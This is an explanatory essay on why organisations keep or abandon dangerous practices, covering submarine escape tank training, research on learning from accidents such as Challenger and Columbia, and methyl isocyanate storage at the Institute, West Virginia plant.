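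Trainees at Gosport worked up to the full depth in stages, which Andrew Tonge, a former submariner, describes in *Goodbye to Gosport's iconic SETT*. They made their first ascents from 9 and 18 metres in shorts and a mask, on a single breath. At 18 metres an instructor held Tonge in place and jabbed his torso until he breathed out. For the last ascent, from 30 metres, trainees wore a hooded escape suit that held air around the face. Instructors clipped the trainee to a wire, and the suit's buoyancy brought them up in about 13 seconds.

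The hood makes a large difference because the trainee can breathe normally on the way up. Knight and Williams estimate that about 1 in 2,500 suited ascents causes injury, and perhaps 1 in 1,900 for people making their first. They regard these as minimum figures, since milder cases probably escaped diagnosis. *Pulmonary barotrauma in divers during emergency free ascent training* (Lafère, Germonpré and Balestra, 2009) reports that a review of 11 countries' records found between 1 and 19 lung injuries per 1,000 ascents made with the head in the water and continuous breathing out. These figures imply that the bare-headed ascent is between 2.5 and 48 times as dangerous as the suited one.

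### The Royal Navy's decisions, 1974 to 2012

Able Seaman Lane became ill after his fourth ascent in the Gosport tank and died in the decompression chamber the next day, although a medical team had been present throughout. The Portsmouth coroner criticised the training at the inquest. According to Hansard, a defence minister, Frank Judd, told Parliament that a board of inquiry had already examined the death and that a wider review would take the coroner's views into account. In the meantime, the navy suspended training in the tank.

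The navy restarted training without the 100-foot "buoyant" ascent. Later trainees such as Tonge still rose from about 100 feet in the hooded suit, but made bare-headed ascents only from shallower water. The navy therefore seems to have stopped using the more dangerous method at that depth while keeping the safer one. The review was less critical of how staff ran the tank. It said that the routines gave trainees "an extremely high degree of protection", according to Hansard, and it praised the instructors' vigilance.

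In 1946 a committee under Captain Philip Ruck-Keene studied escapes from submarines lost before and during the Second World War. It concluded that survivors were "frightened, numb and stupid", as quoted in The Strategist, and could manage only the simplest tasks. It blamed most failures on ignorance of simple physiology and of the equipment, and recommended training that was as realistic as possible. It also found that sailors who used breathing apparatus were no more likely to survive than those who went without, according to the Royal Australian Navy's *Submarine Escape and Rescue* (2008). Because of this evidence, the British navy dropped the apparatus and taught sailors to rise while breathing out, the method that proved hazardous in the tank.

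By the 1980s the Royal Navy preferred rescue, in which a small submersible docks with the sunken boat and takes the crew off without exposing them to the sea. It kept escape as an option because rescue might come too late. Adams and Withey (1988), in *Escape and Rescue from Royal Navy Submarines*, report that the American rescue submersible that Britain relied on was based in San Diego and might take four days to arrive. A 1982 review concluded that the most likely accident was a collision in water no deeper than 180 metres, which was shallow enough for escape.

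According to the Royal Navy, pressurised ascents stopped in 2012. Other accounts give March 2009 and attribute the decision to safer submarines, patrols in water too deep for escape, and the risks of the training. Both dates could be right if the navy suspended the ascents in 2009 and later decided not to resume them, but that is a guess. When the Royal Navy closed the tank in 2020, it cited the move of its submarines to Faslane and advances in submarine design, training and rescue. NATO's rescue system is also based at Faslane, so help would probably reach a British crew sooner than in 1988.

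The first two reasons given for the 2009 decision were, in effect, that crews had become less likely to need the skill. This is a sound kind of reason for ending a drill, and unlike the 1974 suspension, it did not depend on a recent death. But the navy kept escape as a last resort. *Physical and physiological aspects of submarine tower escape* (Loveman, 2017) describes the procedure for survivors in a stranded British submarine. They are to wait for rescue if they can, and if conditions on board become unbearable, they put on the suits and leave through the tower. A crew could therefore have to carry out a procedure that its members have practised only without pressure.

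### Australia and the United States

The Australian navy was still practising buoyant ascents at its base in Western Australia in 2008. It ended them about a decade later, though no particular accident seems to have prompted the decision. A navy spokesperson told The Strategist that a review had assessed both pressurised and unpressurised training against current work health and safety standards. The new training package covers escape, abandoning the boat on the surface and awaiting rescue. The navy described the change as a move away from a "historical escape-focused construct".

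Owen, who also wrote the Strategist article, suspected that cost was another reason. The tank was more than 30 years old and needed investment, and maintenance had interrupted training before. He believed it cost less than $10 million a year to run, which he compared with a reported $1 billion spent on keeping the submarines in service. He thought the low accident rate should have counted in the tank's favour if safety standards had been the only concern. His suspicion is hard to test, because safety concerns and the coming cost of a major refit both gave the navy reason to ask whether it still needed the tank.

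The US Navy withdrew submarine escape training and later brought it back. It began teaching escape in a 100-foot tank in Connecticut in 1930, and within about a year a trainee died after an ascent from only 15 feet (Elliott, 1999, *A Short History of Submarine Escape*). The programme continued, and the tank stayed in use until the 1990s. In 2007 the navy completed a new 40-foot-high trainer with two escape chambers at the same base.

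Injuries returned after the training was reinstated. In a 2020 abstract reproduced on ScienceGate, Edgar, Franco and Dainer counted four gas embolisms among trainees between 2009 and 2019, three of them in a cluster in 2018 and 2019. They weighed the risks and benefits and reaffirmed that the training was relatively safe and cost-effective. In *Buoyant ascent rate profiles for the MK10 and MK11 submarine escape*, Fothergill, Frederick and Hughes (2023) report that the rate of lung injuries in training had risen since the navy changed its escape suit, and compare how fast the old and new suits carry people to the surface. Attributing the injuries to the suit would let the navy fix the equipment and keep the drill, much as the Royal Navy changed the ascents and kept the tank in 1974.

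### What the ascent counts show

The best-known evidence that the training is safe comes from the Turkish navy, which carried out 41,183 ascents over 21 years without a serious lung injury. This record only sets an upper limit on the risk. If each ascent carries a risk r of serious injury, the chance of seeing none in n ascents is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives r of about 3/n (the rule of three), so the upper limit here is 3/41,183, or about 1 in 13,700.

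The Turkish figure conflicts with the rate that Knight and Williams give. At 1 in 2,500, there should have been about 16 serious injuries in the Turkish tank, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million. Depth is one likely reason, since the Turkish trainees rose from 30 and 60 feet, while the British tank was 100 feet deep. The Turkish trainees also had chest X-rays and breathing tests beforehand, and an instructor stopped the ascent of anyone who was not breathing out properly.

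Record-keeping may also account for some of the gap. Surgeon Commander James Francis, of the Royal Navy's Institute of Naval Medicine, wrote in February 1993 that he and a colleague were reviewing the British records again and finding that lung injury was much less common than people had assumed. In many cases, he wrote, nobody could be confident what had gone wrong.

American figures support the higher rate. *Psychological considerations in submarine escape training* (Van Wijk, 2017) cites a review of about 3,000 US escapes over three years. If the navy kept up that pace, it ran about 10,000 escapes in the ten years in which four embolisms occurred, or one embolism for every 2,500 escapes. With only four cases, the true rate could easily be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 9,000, but even the lowest of these rates is above the Turkish limit.

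Applying the break-even test, in which a drill is worthwhile if p × s exceeds q, requires converting these injury rates into deaths per trainee. The table assumes that each trainee makes four ascents, as in the Turkish course, that one serious injury in ten is fatal, and that practice cuts the risk of death in a real escape by 20 percentage points. The one-in-ten figure is probably too high for a tank with a chamber beside it. Lafère and colleagues found no deaths among 34 lung injuries treated at a Brussels centre, although that count would exclude anyone who died before arriving.

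| Serious injuries per ascent | Serious injuries per trainee | Deaths per trainee | Chance of a real escape needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 13,700 (Turkish upper limit) | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 1 in 2,500 (Knight and Williams) | 1 in 625 | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 1,250 |

The last column starts from Adams and Withey's estimate that the worldwide rate of accidental sinkings is less than 0.001 per submarine per year. At that rate, a sailor who spends five years aboard would have a less than 1 in 200 chance of being in a submarine that sinks. Not every sailor in a sunken submarine would make an escape, since some would die at once, some would be too deep and some would wait for rescue. At the Turkish limit, the drill saves as many lives as it takes if about 3% of sailors in sunken submarines have to escape through the tower, and at 1 in 2,500 that share rises to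 16%.

Those shares could be realistic. Some sinkings have trapped many survivors in shallow water, while others, such as the losses of the American submarines Thresher and Scorpion in the 1960s, left nobody to escape. But the sinking rate is an upper limit from nearly 40 years ago. If the true rate today were a tenth as high, the required shares would rise to 29% and 160%. The second is impossible, so at that injury rate the drill would kill more sailors than it saved even if everyone in every sunken submarine needed the tower training. On these figures, a navy can justify the ascents if it trusts the Turkish record and expects its submarines to work in shallow, crowded water. A navy with an injury rate like the American one would need either a high risk of sinking or a larger benefit from practice to justify them.

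### The reply from those who would keep it

Owen argues that practice has a larger benefit than a calculation about individuals can show. When HMS Thetis sank off Liverpool in 1939, four men got out. By his account, the fifth panicked, did not follow the procedure and died in the escape chamber, which made it unusable for everyone still aboard. Ninety-nine people died. One badly prepared sailor can therefore cause many other deaths. Suppose that practice cuts the chance that an escaper blocks the tower by one percentage point, and that on average 20 people are waiting behind. These invented figures would add 0.2 to the benefit per trainee, which would double it and halve the chance of a real escape needed to break even. Later towers reduce the danger, because the crew can close the upper hatch from inside the submarine and drain the chamber for the next person.

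Another argument for escape training is that crews may need it in war. Owen takes from the 1946 report that nobody will come to rescue a submarine sunk in an operational area, so its crew can only escape. The peacetime rate of sinking therefore has little bearing on what a wartime crew needs. A navy that stopped the training could restart it if war seemed likely, but only with a tank and experienced instructors, and it may have given up both.

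He also doubts that classroom teaching is enough. Instructors repeatedly tell trainees not to hold their breath, yet many still need a jab in the abdomen during the ascent. This is good evidence that instruction alone is not enough, but it is less clear that a few ascents in warm, well-lit water fix the habit for years. Knight and Williams note that divers need 17 to 21 repetitions to become competent at a complicated skill such as sharing one air supply. They argue that practice can't show a trainee what the emergency feels like, because no school can allow real panic. For sport divers, they recommend a routine simple enough to remember without rehearsing the whole emergency, in which the diver keeps the mouthpiece in, keeps trying to breathe in and out, and drops the weights.

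Most research on submariners has not measured survival. Van Wijk finds that studies of escape and other safety training agree that its main effect is to make people more confident of coping. Confidence may well help in a dark, flooding compartment, but Van Wijk also cites research in which escaping from a real submarine caused more stress, and impaired memory more, than escaping from a simulator. The 20 percentage points in the calculation above therefore remain an assumption.

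Sport diving offers a rough test of what happens when an organisation stops a risky drill. Belgian divers used to practise "free ascents", swimming up from as deep as 40 metres without a mouthpiece. Of the 34 lung injuries that the Brussels centre treated between 1995 and 2005, 28 came from some kind of ascent training and four from ordinary dives. Lafère and colleagues concluded that the exercise was more dangerous than the emergency it was meant to prepare people for. The Belgian federation dropped it, and doctors recorded five lung injuries in the whole country over the next ten years (Lafère, Germonpré and colleagues, *Decreased incidence of pulmonary barotrauma after discontinuation of emergency free ascent training*, 2018). Injuries on ordinary dives also fell, although one would expect them to rise if the training had been protecting people.

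The comparison is incomplete, because a count of lung injuries leaves out divers who run out of air and drown. Better equipment may also have helped. Still, the comparison is consistent with experience of a milder version of the drill, in which students keep the mouthpiece in. PADI, the largest diver-training agency, reported two deaths in nearly four million of these training ascents, according to Diving and Hyperbaric Medicine (2017).

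Navies cannot easily repeat the Belgian test. Belgian divers made nearly a million dives a year, enough for a change in training to show up in the injury figures within a decade. Real escapes from submarines are so rare that if the Royal Navy and the Australian navy made the wrong decision, they might not find out until a submarine sinks in shallow water with survivors aboard.

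## Why organisations learn from accidents or forget them: research since 1978

Navies see too few real escapes to learn much from them, but airlines, railways and coal mines have had enough accidents for researchers to measure what happened afterwards. Most found that organisations become safer after an accident, and some found that the improvement fades within a few years. Earlier, three sociologists had tried to explain why organisations keep dangerous practices.

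### Why organisations miss the warnings

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, read official reports on 84 accidents and disasters for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He concluded that a disaster has an incubation period, often lasting years, in which events that contradict the organisation's beliefs about danger pile up without anyone acting on them. In 1966 a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses at Aberfan, in Wales, and killed 144 people. Tips there had slid before, and the local council had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school, but the board thought of mining safety as an underground matter. In Turner's account, the disaster ends the incubation period because people can no longer hold the old belief, and they rewrite their rules to fit what they have learned. An organisation is therefore likely to keep a dangerous practice until a disaster discredits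 the belief behind it. A near miss is less likely to discredit that belief, since people can often interpret it in a way that fits.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought that some systems would go on having accidents however well people learned. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of work on the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that small faults will sometimes cause a catastrophe in systems where they can combine in ways operators cannot foresee and where each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. He added that an extra safety device can give faults one more way to combine. He thought modifying such systems would not solve the problem, so he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He expected the organisations that run these systems to blame their operators instead.

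Airlines are a difficult case for Perrow's theory, because flying is complex and fast but has become much safer. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces figures in which American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86. Perrow later suggested that the industry did well partly because it spread information about errors efficiently.

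Diane Vaughan, also an American sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would not damage the rings, but from 1981 they found eroded rings on boosters from successful flights. Each time they studied the damage and judged it tolerable, and flights continued. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in unusual cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the people involved had largely followed the rules but had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because nothing had yet gone wrong, a process she called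 the normalisation of deviance.

The shuttle's successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and by the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight.

If Turner is right, a disaster should change the beliefs that led to it. Vaughan's account is less hopeful, because new managers working under the same schedules and procedures would learn to tolerate new warning signs. Both accounts can be tested against what later happened at NASA.

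### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. It redesigned the booster joint, set up a safety office at its headquarters and stopped launching commercial satellites, which had added to schedule pressure. The redesigned joint did not fail on any of the 110 later flights.

On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered on 1 February, hot gas got into the wing and the seven astronauts died. The shuttle's specifications did not allow debris to hit it, but foam had fallen off on most flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. By then NASA had flown 87 missions in a row without losing a crew, a record that rules out only a risk above about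 1 in 29 per flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, gave as much weight to NASA's organisational culture as to the foam. It found that the safety staff were funded by the programme they were supposed to check, and that the shuttle's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA had fixed the joint permanently but was accepting damage again within 17 years. This fits Vaughan's account better than Turner's, although it is one organisation's history, and a new joint could not have protected the wing from foam.

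Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on the shuttle Atlantis. Atlantis returned safely and NASA kept flying. Madsen and Desai (2010), in a study of rocket launches summarised by strategy+business, attributed the different responses to one mission's success and the other's catastrophic end. After Columbia, NASA grounded the shuttle again, added inspections in orbit and retired the fleet in 2011, before it had another American spacecraft to carry its crews.

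### Accident records in five industries

Haunschild and Sullivan wanted to know which accidents airlines learn from. They took 310 American airlines and the 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents these had between 1983 and 1997, and coded the causes into 23 categories. They then measured how varied each airline's causes had been with the formula

diversity = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0, and an accident with four different causes scores ln 4, or 1.39. Each airline's score covered the previous three years, with older accidents counting for less. A regression then related the score to the airline's later rate of accidents and incidents, controlling for its size, age, profits and past accidents.

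Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. One standard deviation more variety was associated with 0.88 fewer when the researchers measured it within single accidents, and 1.66 fewer when they pooled all of an airline's accidents. They think that varied causes force an airline to look beyond the pilot. An airline executive told them about a pilot who took off without de-icing and a maintenance crew who forgot to replace engine covers. The airline found the common cause, a rush to leave on time, only when it examined both incidents.

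Airlines that had made more errors of one type did not make fewer errors of that type later, except in accidents with a single cause. The benefit of having varied accidents did not extend to the largest airlines, which seemed to improve with the experience of the whole industry.

Railways also learn from one another. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it gained less from its own experience and more from other railways' experience. Railways may therefore look elsewhere for new practices when they are far from their target, and adjust their existing ones when they are close to it.

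*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) studied how long an accident's effect on safety lasts, using data on 20,864 American coal mines and 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. A fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. The effect then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident cut the chance of a fatal one by 7% for a year.

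The 85% estimate is probably based on few repeat accidents. Madsen estimated that a mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. If every mine carried that average risk, chance alone would produce only seven or eight repeat accidents within two years of the 938. Bigger and more dangerous mines would have had more, so the number is uncertain, but it may have been small enough that a few more or fewer would noticeably change the estimate.

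Madsen suggested that deaths remind miners to pay more attention to procedures they already have. If so, a mine can become much safer for two years while keeping every practice it had before the accident. All the studies of accident rates are therefore limited as evidence about withdrawal, because a fall in accidents doesn't show that an organisation ended any practice.

Madsen and Desai studied more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to have later launches fail than those with no failures on record. Knowledge from failures also faded more slowly than knowledge from successes, according to a later summary in Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* (2024).

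Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed their theory from Challenger and Columbia and tested it on firms that introduced drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Studying drug companies let them observe where an organisation directs its effort after an accident. Of 146 firms, 48 had a serious error, such as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a refusal by the regulator or a new warning on the label, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). After an error, firms applied for fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles on clinical trials. Later they drifted back towards innovation.

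Polidoro said that no firm in the sample managed to focus equally on both goals. The results support the idea that firms swing between them, but patents and trials are only approximate measures of managers' priorities. Some of the extra testing may also have been required, because a regulator that refuses a drug often wants more evidence before it will reconsider.

Liu and Triantis simulated this cycle. In their model, how quickly an organisation responds to one serious error affects how well it learns from later ones, and safety-minded firms learn less from failure because they have fewer errors. The simulation uses no new data, and its equations assume that attention rises after an error and then fades, so it cannot confirm that real organisations behave this way. It can help researchers decide what to measure.

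### Learning that appears in random data

Interviews and fieldwork are less encouraging than the accident records. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations deal with failure, asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said that managers treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy, which discourages people from reporting failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) offers a statistical reason for the disagreement between the two kinds of evidence.

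Researchers often estimate the chance of failure from two running totals, an organisation's past successes and its past failures. Suppose a hospital's operations fail at random 1% of the time and the hospital never improves. If the operations are grouped by how many failures came before them, each group is a run of successes ending in one failure, because the next operation after a failure belongs to a new group. Within a group, the failure always comes when the total of successes is highest. A regression that holds past failures constant will therefore show failure becoming more likely as successes accumulate. Because the true risk is constant, the regression has to offset this by showing that past failures reduce the risk, which looks like learning.

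Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 operations in this way. Each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, although the true risk was only 1% throughout. Because running totals keep growing, ordinary significance tests also produce far more false positives than the usual 5%. When the researchers instead looked at the next few liver transplants after a failed one, they found no direct evidence of learning. In some versions of the analysis, a failure made another failure more likely.

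They named the railway, launch and airline studies among those with similar methods, but did not rerun them. The launch study seems most exposed, because it uses running totals of both successes and failures. The airline study is less exposed, because it counts accidents over three years and its main result concerns their variety, not their number. The coal study was not on their list, and totals that only grow seem unlikely to produce a benefit that disappears after five years.

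The article won the *Strategy Science* best paper award in 2026. The award committee thought that qualitative studies are more informative on this question unless researchers correct the flaw (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*). Detailed histories such as Vaughan's therefore deserve more weight than their small number alone would justify.

### Opportunity, motivation and ability

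Liver transplants may also be unusually difficult to learn from, because a patient can die after a well-performed operation. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, call this a spurious failure. A spurious success is a flawed process that happens to end well, as in every shuttle flight that returned with damaged O-rings. Where spurious failures and successes are common, people can learn little from outcomes about whether a practice is sound.

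Their review of the research explains learning by three conditions: opportunity, motivation and ability. Opportunity means having information about failures and time to analyse it. Motivation means being willing to devote attention and money to preventing more failures. Ability means having the skill to find the causes and change what people do. An organisation can have one without the others. Thiokol's engineers had information about the rings, for example, but the managers who decided to launch had a schedule to keep.

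Blame weakens the opportunity and motivation to learn, because people report fewer errors when they expect punishment. It also directs attention to the wrong cause. Investigators had attributed 70% to 80% of industrial accidents to operators, but the share was 30% to 40% in a re-examination cited by Perrow. An organisation that dismisses the operator can believe it has dealt with the accident and keep the risky practice.

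Publicity has mixed effects on motivation. Railways that received more press coverage after an accident invested more in new track. But when near misses involving air traffic controllers received more coverage, organisations learned less from them. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that outsiders see a near miss as a disaster barely avoided, while insiders see a mistake that somebody caught in time. Haunschild and Sullivan cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that militaries continued several nuclear-alert activities even after the near miss of the Cuban missile crisis had shown their dangers.

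Ability is harder to study because researchers rarely measure it directly. In one study, 16 heart surgery clinics adopted the same new method and improved at different speeds, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of operations. The researchers attributed the difference to ability because they had ruled out the other explanations they could test. Israeli fighter crews build ability by comparing what they remember of each mission with film from the aircraft's cameras, and so discover how unreliable their impressions were.

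Most of the studies test only one or two of the three conditions, so it is unclear whether an organisation needs all of them. But Dahlin and colleagues conclude that accident rates can rise again unless the organisation builds the lesson into equipment or routines, which fits NASA's experience.

### When an organisation can drop an established practice

An organisation may learn that a practice is dangerous and still be unable to imagine working without it. *The Antecedents of Deinstitutionalization* (1992), by the management scholar Christine Oliver, examines why established practices end. It describes political pressures, such as poor results or a change in who holds power; functional pressures, which arise when the practice no longer works well enough; and social pressures, such as new laws or staff who do not share the old assumptions. Habit and inertia work against all three.

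Aksom (2021), in *Deinstitutionalization revisited*, thinks that Oliver overestimated how often organisations can drop institutionalised practices. Oliver wrote that people see a truly institutionalised practice as "the only natural and obvious way to conduct an activity". Aksom argues that people who see a practice this way will not compare it with alternatives, so disappointing results cannot end it. Organisations can drop popular practices because they adopted them for their usefulness or prestige and still judge them by those standards. In Aksom's view, researchers have mistaken the decline of popular practices for the end of institutionalised ones.

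The distinction is useful, but it risks being circular. If an organisation drops a practice after 60 years, Aksom can reply that it was never entrenched. Testing the theory requires measuring how firmly people took the practice for granted before the accident. If they defend it with evidence, it may be less entrenched. In its 1974 review, the Royal Navy argued that escape training improved a submariner's chances, a claim others could check, and it eventually gave up pressurised ascents. A review that didn't consider whether the training worked would have been a stronger sign of entrenchment.

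Outside pressure also complicates Aksom's argument. A regulator or a court can stop a practice that insiders cannot question, although the insiders may bring it back when the pressure ends.

### Seven predicted drivers

The research suggests seven influences on whether an organisation ends a dangerous practice. None of the statistical studies directly counted withdrawals of practices, so the evidence is weaker for these decisions than for accident rates.

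- Severity: the evidence is moderate that deaths prompt more caution than minor accidents do, mainly because of the coal study. It is weak for lasting change. Among airlines, those with more severe past accidents had higher accident rates afterwards, although airlines that flew few types of aircraft showed the opposite.
- Repetition: the evidence is weak and mixed. Repeated accidents of one type did not generally make airlines better at preventing that type. Repeated warnings without serious harm can make people more tolerant of the danger, as at NASA.
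- An available substitute: the evidence comes mostly from individual cases, such as the flight simulators that let airlines stop practising engine failures in the air. It is plausible that a substitute matters a great deal, because the organisation can end the danger without giving up the purpose, but none of the studies above tested this.
- Outside enforcement: the evidence is moderate. Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours*, include outside investigators' recommendations and new regulation among four routes by which railways learn. A fatal accident at one coal mine also cut the risk at other American mines by 2.5% to 3%, and the effect grew after three or four years, probably because of regulation.
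- Cost: the evidence is moderate that commercial goals regain attention after an accident, as they did at the drug firms. The effect on a practice depends on who pays. Cost can end an expensive drill that saves lives and protect a profitable activity that kills people.
- Tie to identity: the evidence is the weakest of the seven. Aksom's argument is theoretical, and researchers would need a measure of attachment that does not depend on whether the practice survived.
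- Staff turnover: the evidence is suggestive. About 37% of mining employees leave each year, and if they left at random, only about 10% of those present at an accident would remain after five years, which is when the protection had gone. Madsen offered turnover as a possible explanation and did not test it. Oliver's work points the other way for the practice itself, since newcomers may also question a dangerous routine that their predecessors took for granted.

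## Hazardous practices in chemical plants, refineries and power stations, 1984 to 2011

Of the seven predicted drivers, cost and an available substitute are the easiest to study in industry, because companies often record what a safer method would have cost and why they rejected it. For more than 25 years after a chemical killed thousands of people at Bhopal, a pesticide plant in West Virginia kept storing the same chemical. A Texas refinery kept a vent designed in the 1950s until 15 people died near it, and power station builders cleaned new pipes by blasting natural gas through them until an explosion killed six people. In each case, other companies were already using something safer. Much of the evidence comes from the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot fine companies or write rules.

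### Storing methyl isocyanate at Institute

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a liquid that evaporates easily, reacts violently with water and damages the lungs at very low concentrations. In December 1984 it escaped from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, and killed more than 3,000 people almost at once. Union Carbide also made MIC at Institute, a community beside a university nine miles west of Charleston, West Virginia, and turned it into insecticides.

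The plant needed a stock of MIC because its MIC unit ran best without stopping for most of the year, while some insecticides needed the chemical for only four or five months. The stock peaked at 1 million pounds (about 450 tonnes), according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), which Congress funded.

Union Carbide once made carbaryl, its main insecticide at Institute, without MIC. It changed the process in 1978 because the old one corroded equipment, produced more waste and turned less of the raw material into product (86% against 92%). The National Research Council thought the change might well have reduced the plant's overall risk, because the pollution it prevented was a continuing harm, while a large MIC leak was only a possibility. Going back to the old process would therefore have increased pollution.

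After Bhopal, Union Carbide shut the MIC unit for several months, fitted $5 million of safety equipment and restarted it. In August 1985 a leak of other chemicals from the plant sent 136 people to hospital. Residents formed People Concerned About MIC, which campaigned for the next 25 years to have the chemical removed.

Two of the plant's customers responded in different ways when Bhopal led to restrictions on transporting MIC. DuPont used it to make the insecticide methomyl at La Porte, Texas. Within about two years of Bhopal, the company had replaced bulk storage with a process that produced MIC and consumed it immediately, so that only a few pounds were in the equipment at any time. FMC, another pesticide maker, moved its production to Institute, next to the supply. DuPont's plant still handled other poisons, and in 2014 a leak of methyl mercaptan, another ingredient of methomyl, killed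 four workers there.

The owners of the Institute plant repeatedly looked for alternatives. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) and the National Research Council's study record the main ones and why the owners did not adopt them.

| Owner and date | Alternative | Reason for not adopting it |
|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide, from 1976 | Attach MIC to another chemical that makes it less dangerous | The other chemical was hard to remove and contaminated the insecticide |
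| Union Carbide, July 1984 | A process using a palladium catalyst and no MIC | The catalyst alone would have cost over $14 per pound of insecticide |
| Rhône-Poulenc, February 1989 | DuPont's process | Not recorded, possibly patents |
| Rhône-Poulenc, 1989 to 1991 | A small MIC unit on each of four production lines | Four times as many places for an accident |
| Bayer, up to 2010 | A process from the Italian company Enichem | By Bayer's account, a by-product made the pesticides almost 50% less effective |

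Some of these objections were about safety or chemistry and may have been sound. But the comparison favoured the existing process, because its equipment was already paid for and a new process could have changed the purity of the product. That change would have required new approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and perhaps cost a growing season's sales. Bayer's comparison also left out how much MIC each process would store and how likely a leak into the community was, which were the main reasons for considering a change.

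Rhône-Poulenc, a French company that bought the plant in 1986, mostly added safeguards. In 1994 it finished a $50 million modernisation, with new cooling, leak detectors and back-up power. The project also cut the plant's capacity to make MIC by more than 80%, to 22 million pounds a year, largely because DuPont and other customers no longer bought it. The plant still stored a large amount of MIC. In the company's worst-case scenario, according to the National Research Council, an underground tank would release 253,600 pounds, which could threaten lives up to nine miles away.

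In August 1993 an explosion in the plant's methomyl unit killed a worker. Hazo Carter, president of the neighbouring college, complained to the plant manager that a tank holding 30,000 pounds of MIC stood within 250 feet of the blast. The explosion was a near miss for MIC and showed precisely what the hazard was, but the plant kept storing MIC above ground beside the unit until August 2010.

### The 2008 explosion and the end of production

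Bayer acquired the plant in 2002. By then its owners allowed up to 200,000 pounds of MIC on site, or about ten days of normal production. In July 2007 Bayer told the EPA that it had already "minimized" its stocks "as far as practicable".

On 28 August 2008 staff were restarting the methomyl unit with a new control system and a new vessel for breaking down waste. Operators bypassed safety devices and fed in waste before they had filled the vessel with solvent and heated it. The vessel exploded, killing two employees, and emergency managers told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors. Claims Journal's *Safety Lapses Found in West Virginia Bayer Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009) reported that a tank containing more than 13,000 pounds of MIC stood about 80 feet away. Debris hit the steel mesh around the tank but did not damage the tank. The Board calculated that the mesh and its frame would have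 given only marginal protection if the vessel itself had flown towards the tank, although only a narrow range of paths would have caused a leak.

The accident also exposed a weakness in relying on added safeguards. Three safeguards that each fail independently once in 10,000 times will all fail together once in a trillion times. The National Research Council uses this example to explain Bhopal, where the failures were linked. At Institute, operators had bypassed the safety devices, and the MIC detectors near the unit had been out of service since May. Poor management can disable several safeguards at once, but a smaller stock limits the harm even if they all fail.

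Bayer first claimed that many of the documents the Board wanted were secret under a maritime security law. Its US president, William Buckner, admitted to a House subcommittee in April 2009 that one motive was to prevent a public debate about MIC. Congress then barred companies from using the law in that way. In May the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked the Board to examine how Bayer could reduce or eliminate MIC, and Congress later provided $600,000 for the National Research Council's study.

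In August 2009 Bayer announced that it would cut its maximum stock of methyl isocyanate (MIC) by 80%, from 200,000 pounds to 40,000, and stop storing it above ground. It expected the work to take about 12 months and cost $25 million, with no job losses, according to ISHN's *Bayer vows to reduce inventory of MIC at Institute* (2009). The company cited "the concerns of public officials and the site's neighbors". It could make the cut partly because it needed less MIC. The explosion had wrecked the methomyl unit, which Bayer decided not to rebuild, and the EPA had moved that spring to ban carbofuran, another insecticide made from MIC at the site.

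No specific analysis seems to have supported the 40,000-pound limit. Bayer's corporate managers chose the figure, and the plant confirmed only that it was feasible. A smaller stock means starting and stopping the equipment more often, and the 2008 explosion happened during a restart. The reduction was probably still an improvement, since it made the worst possible accident less severe, but nobody had worked out whether 30,000 or 60,000 pounds would have been safer.

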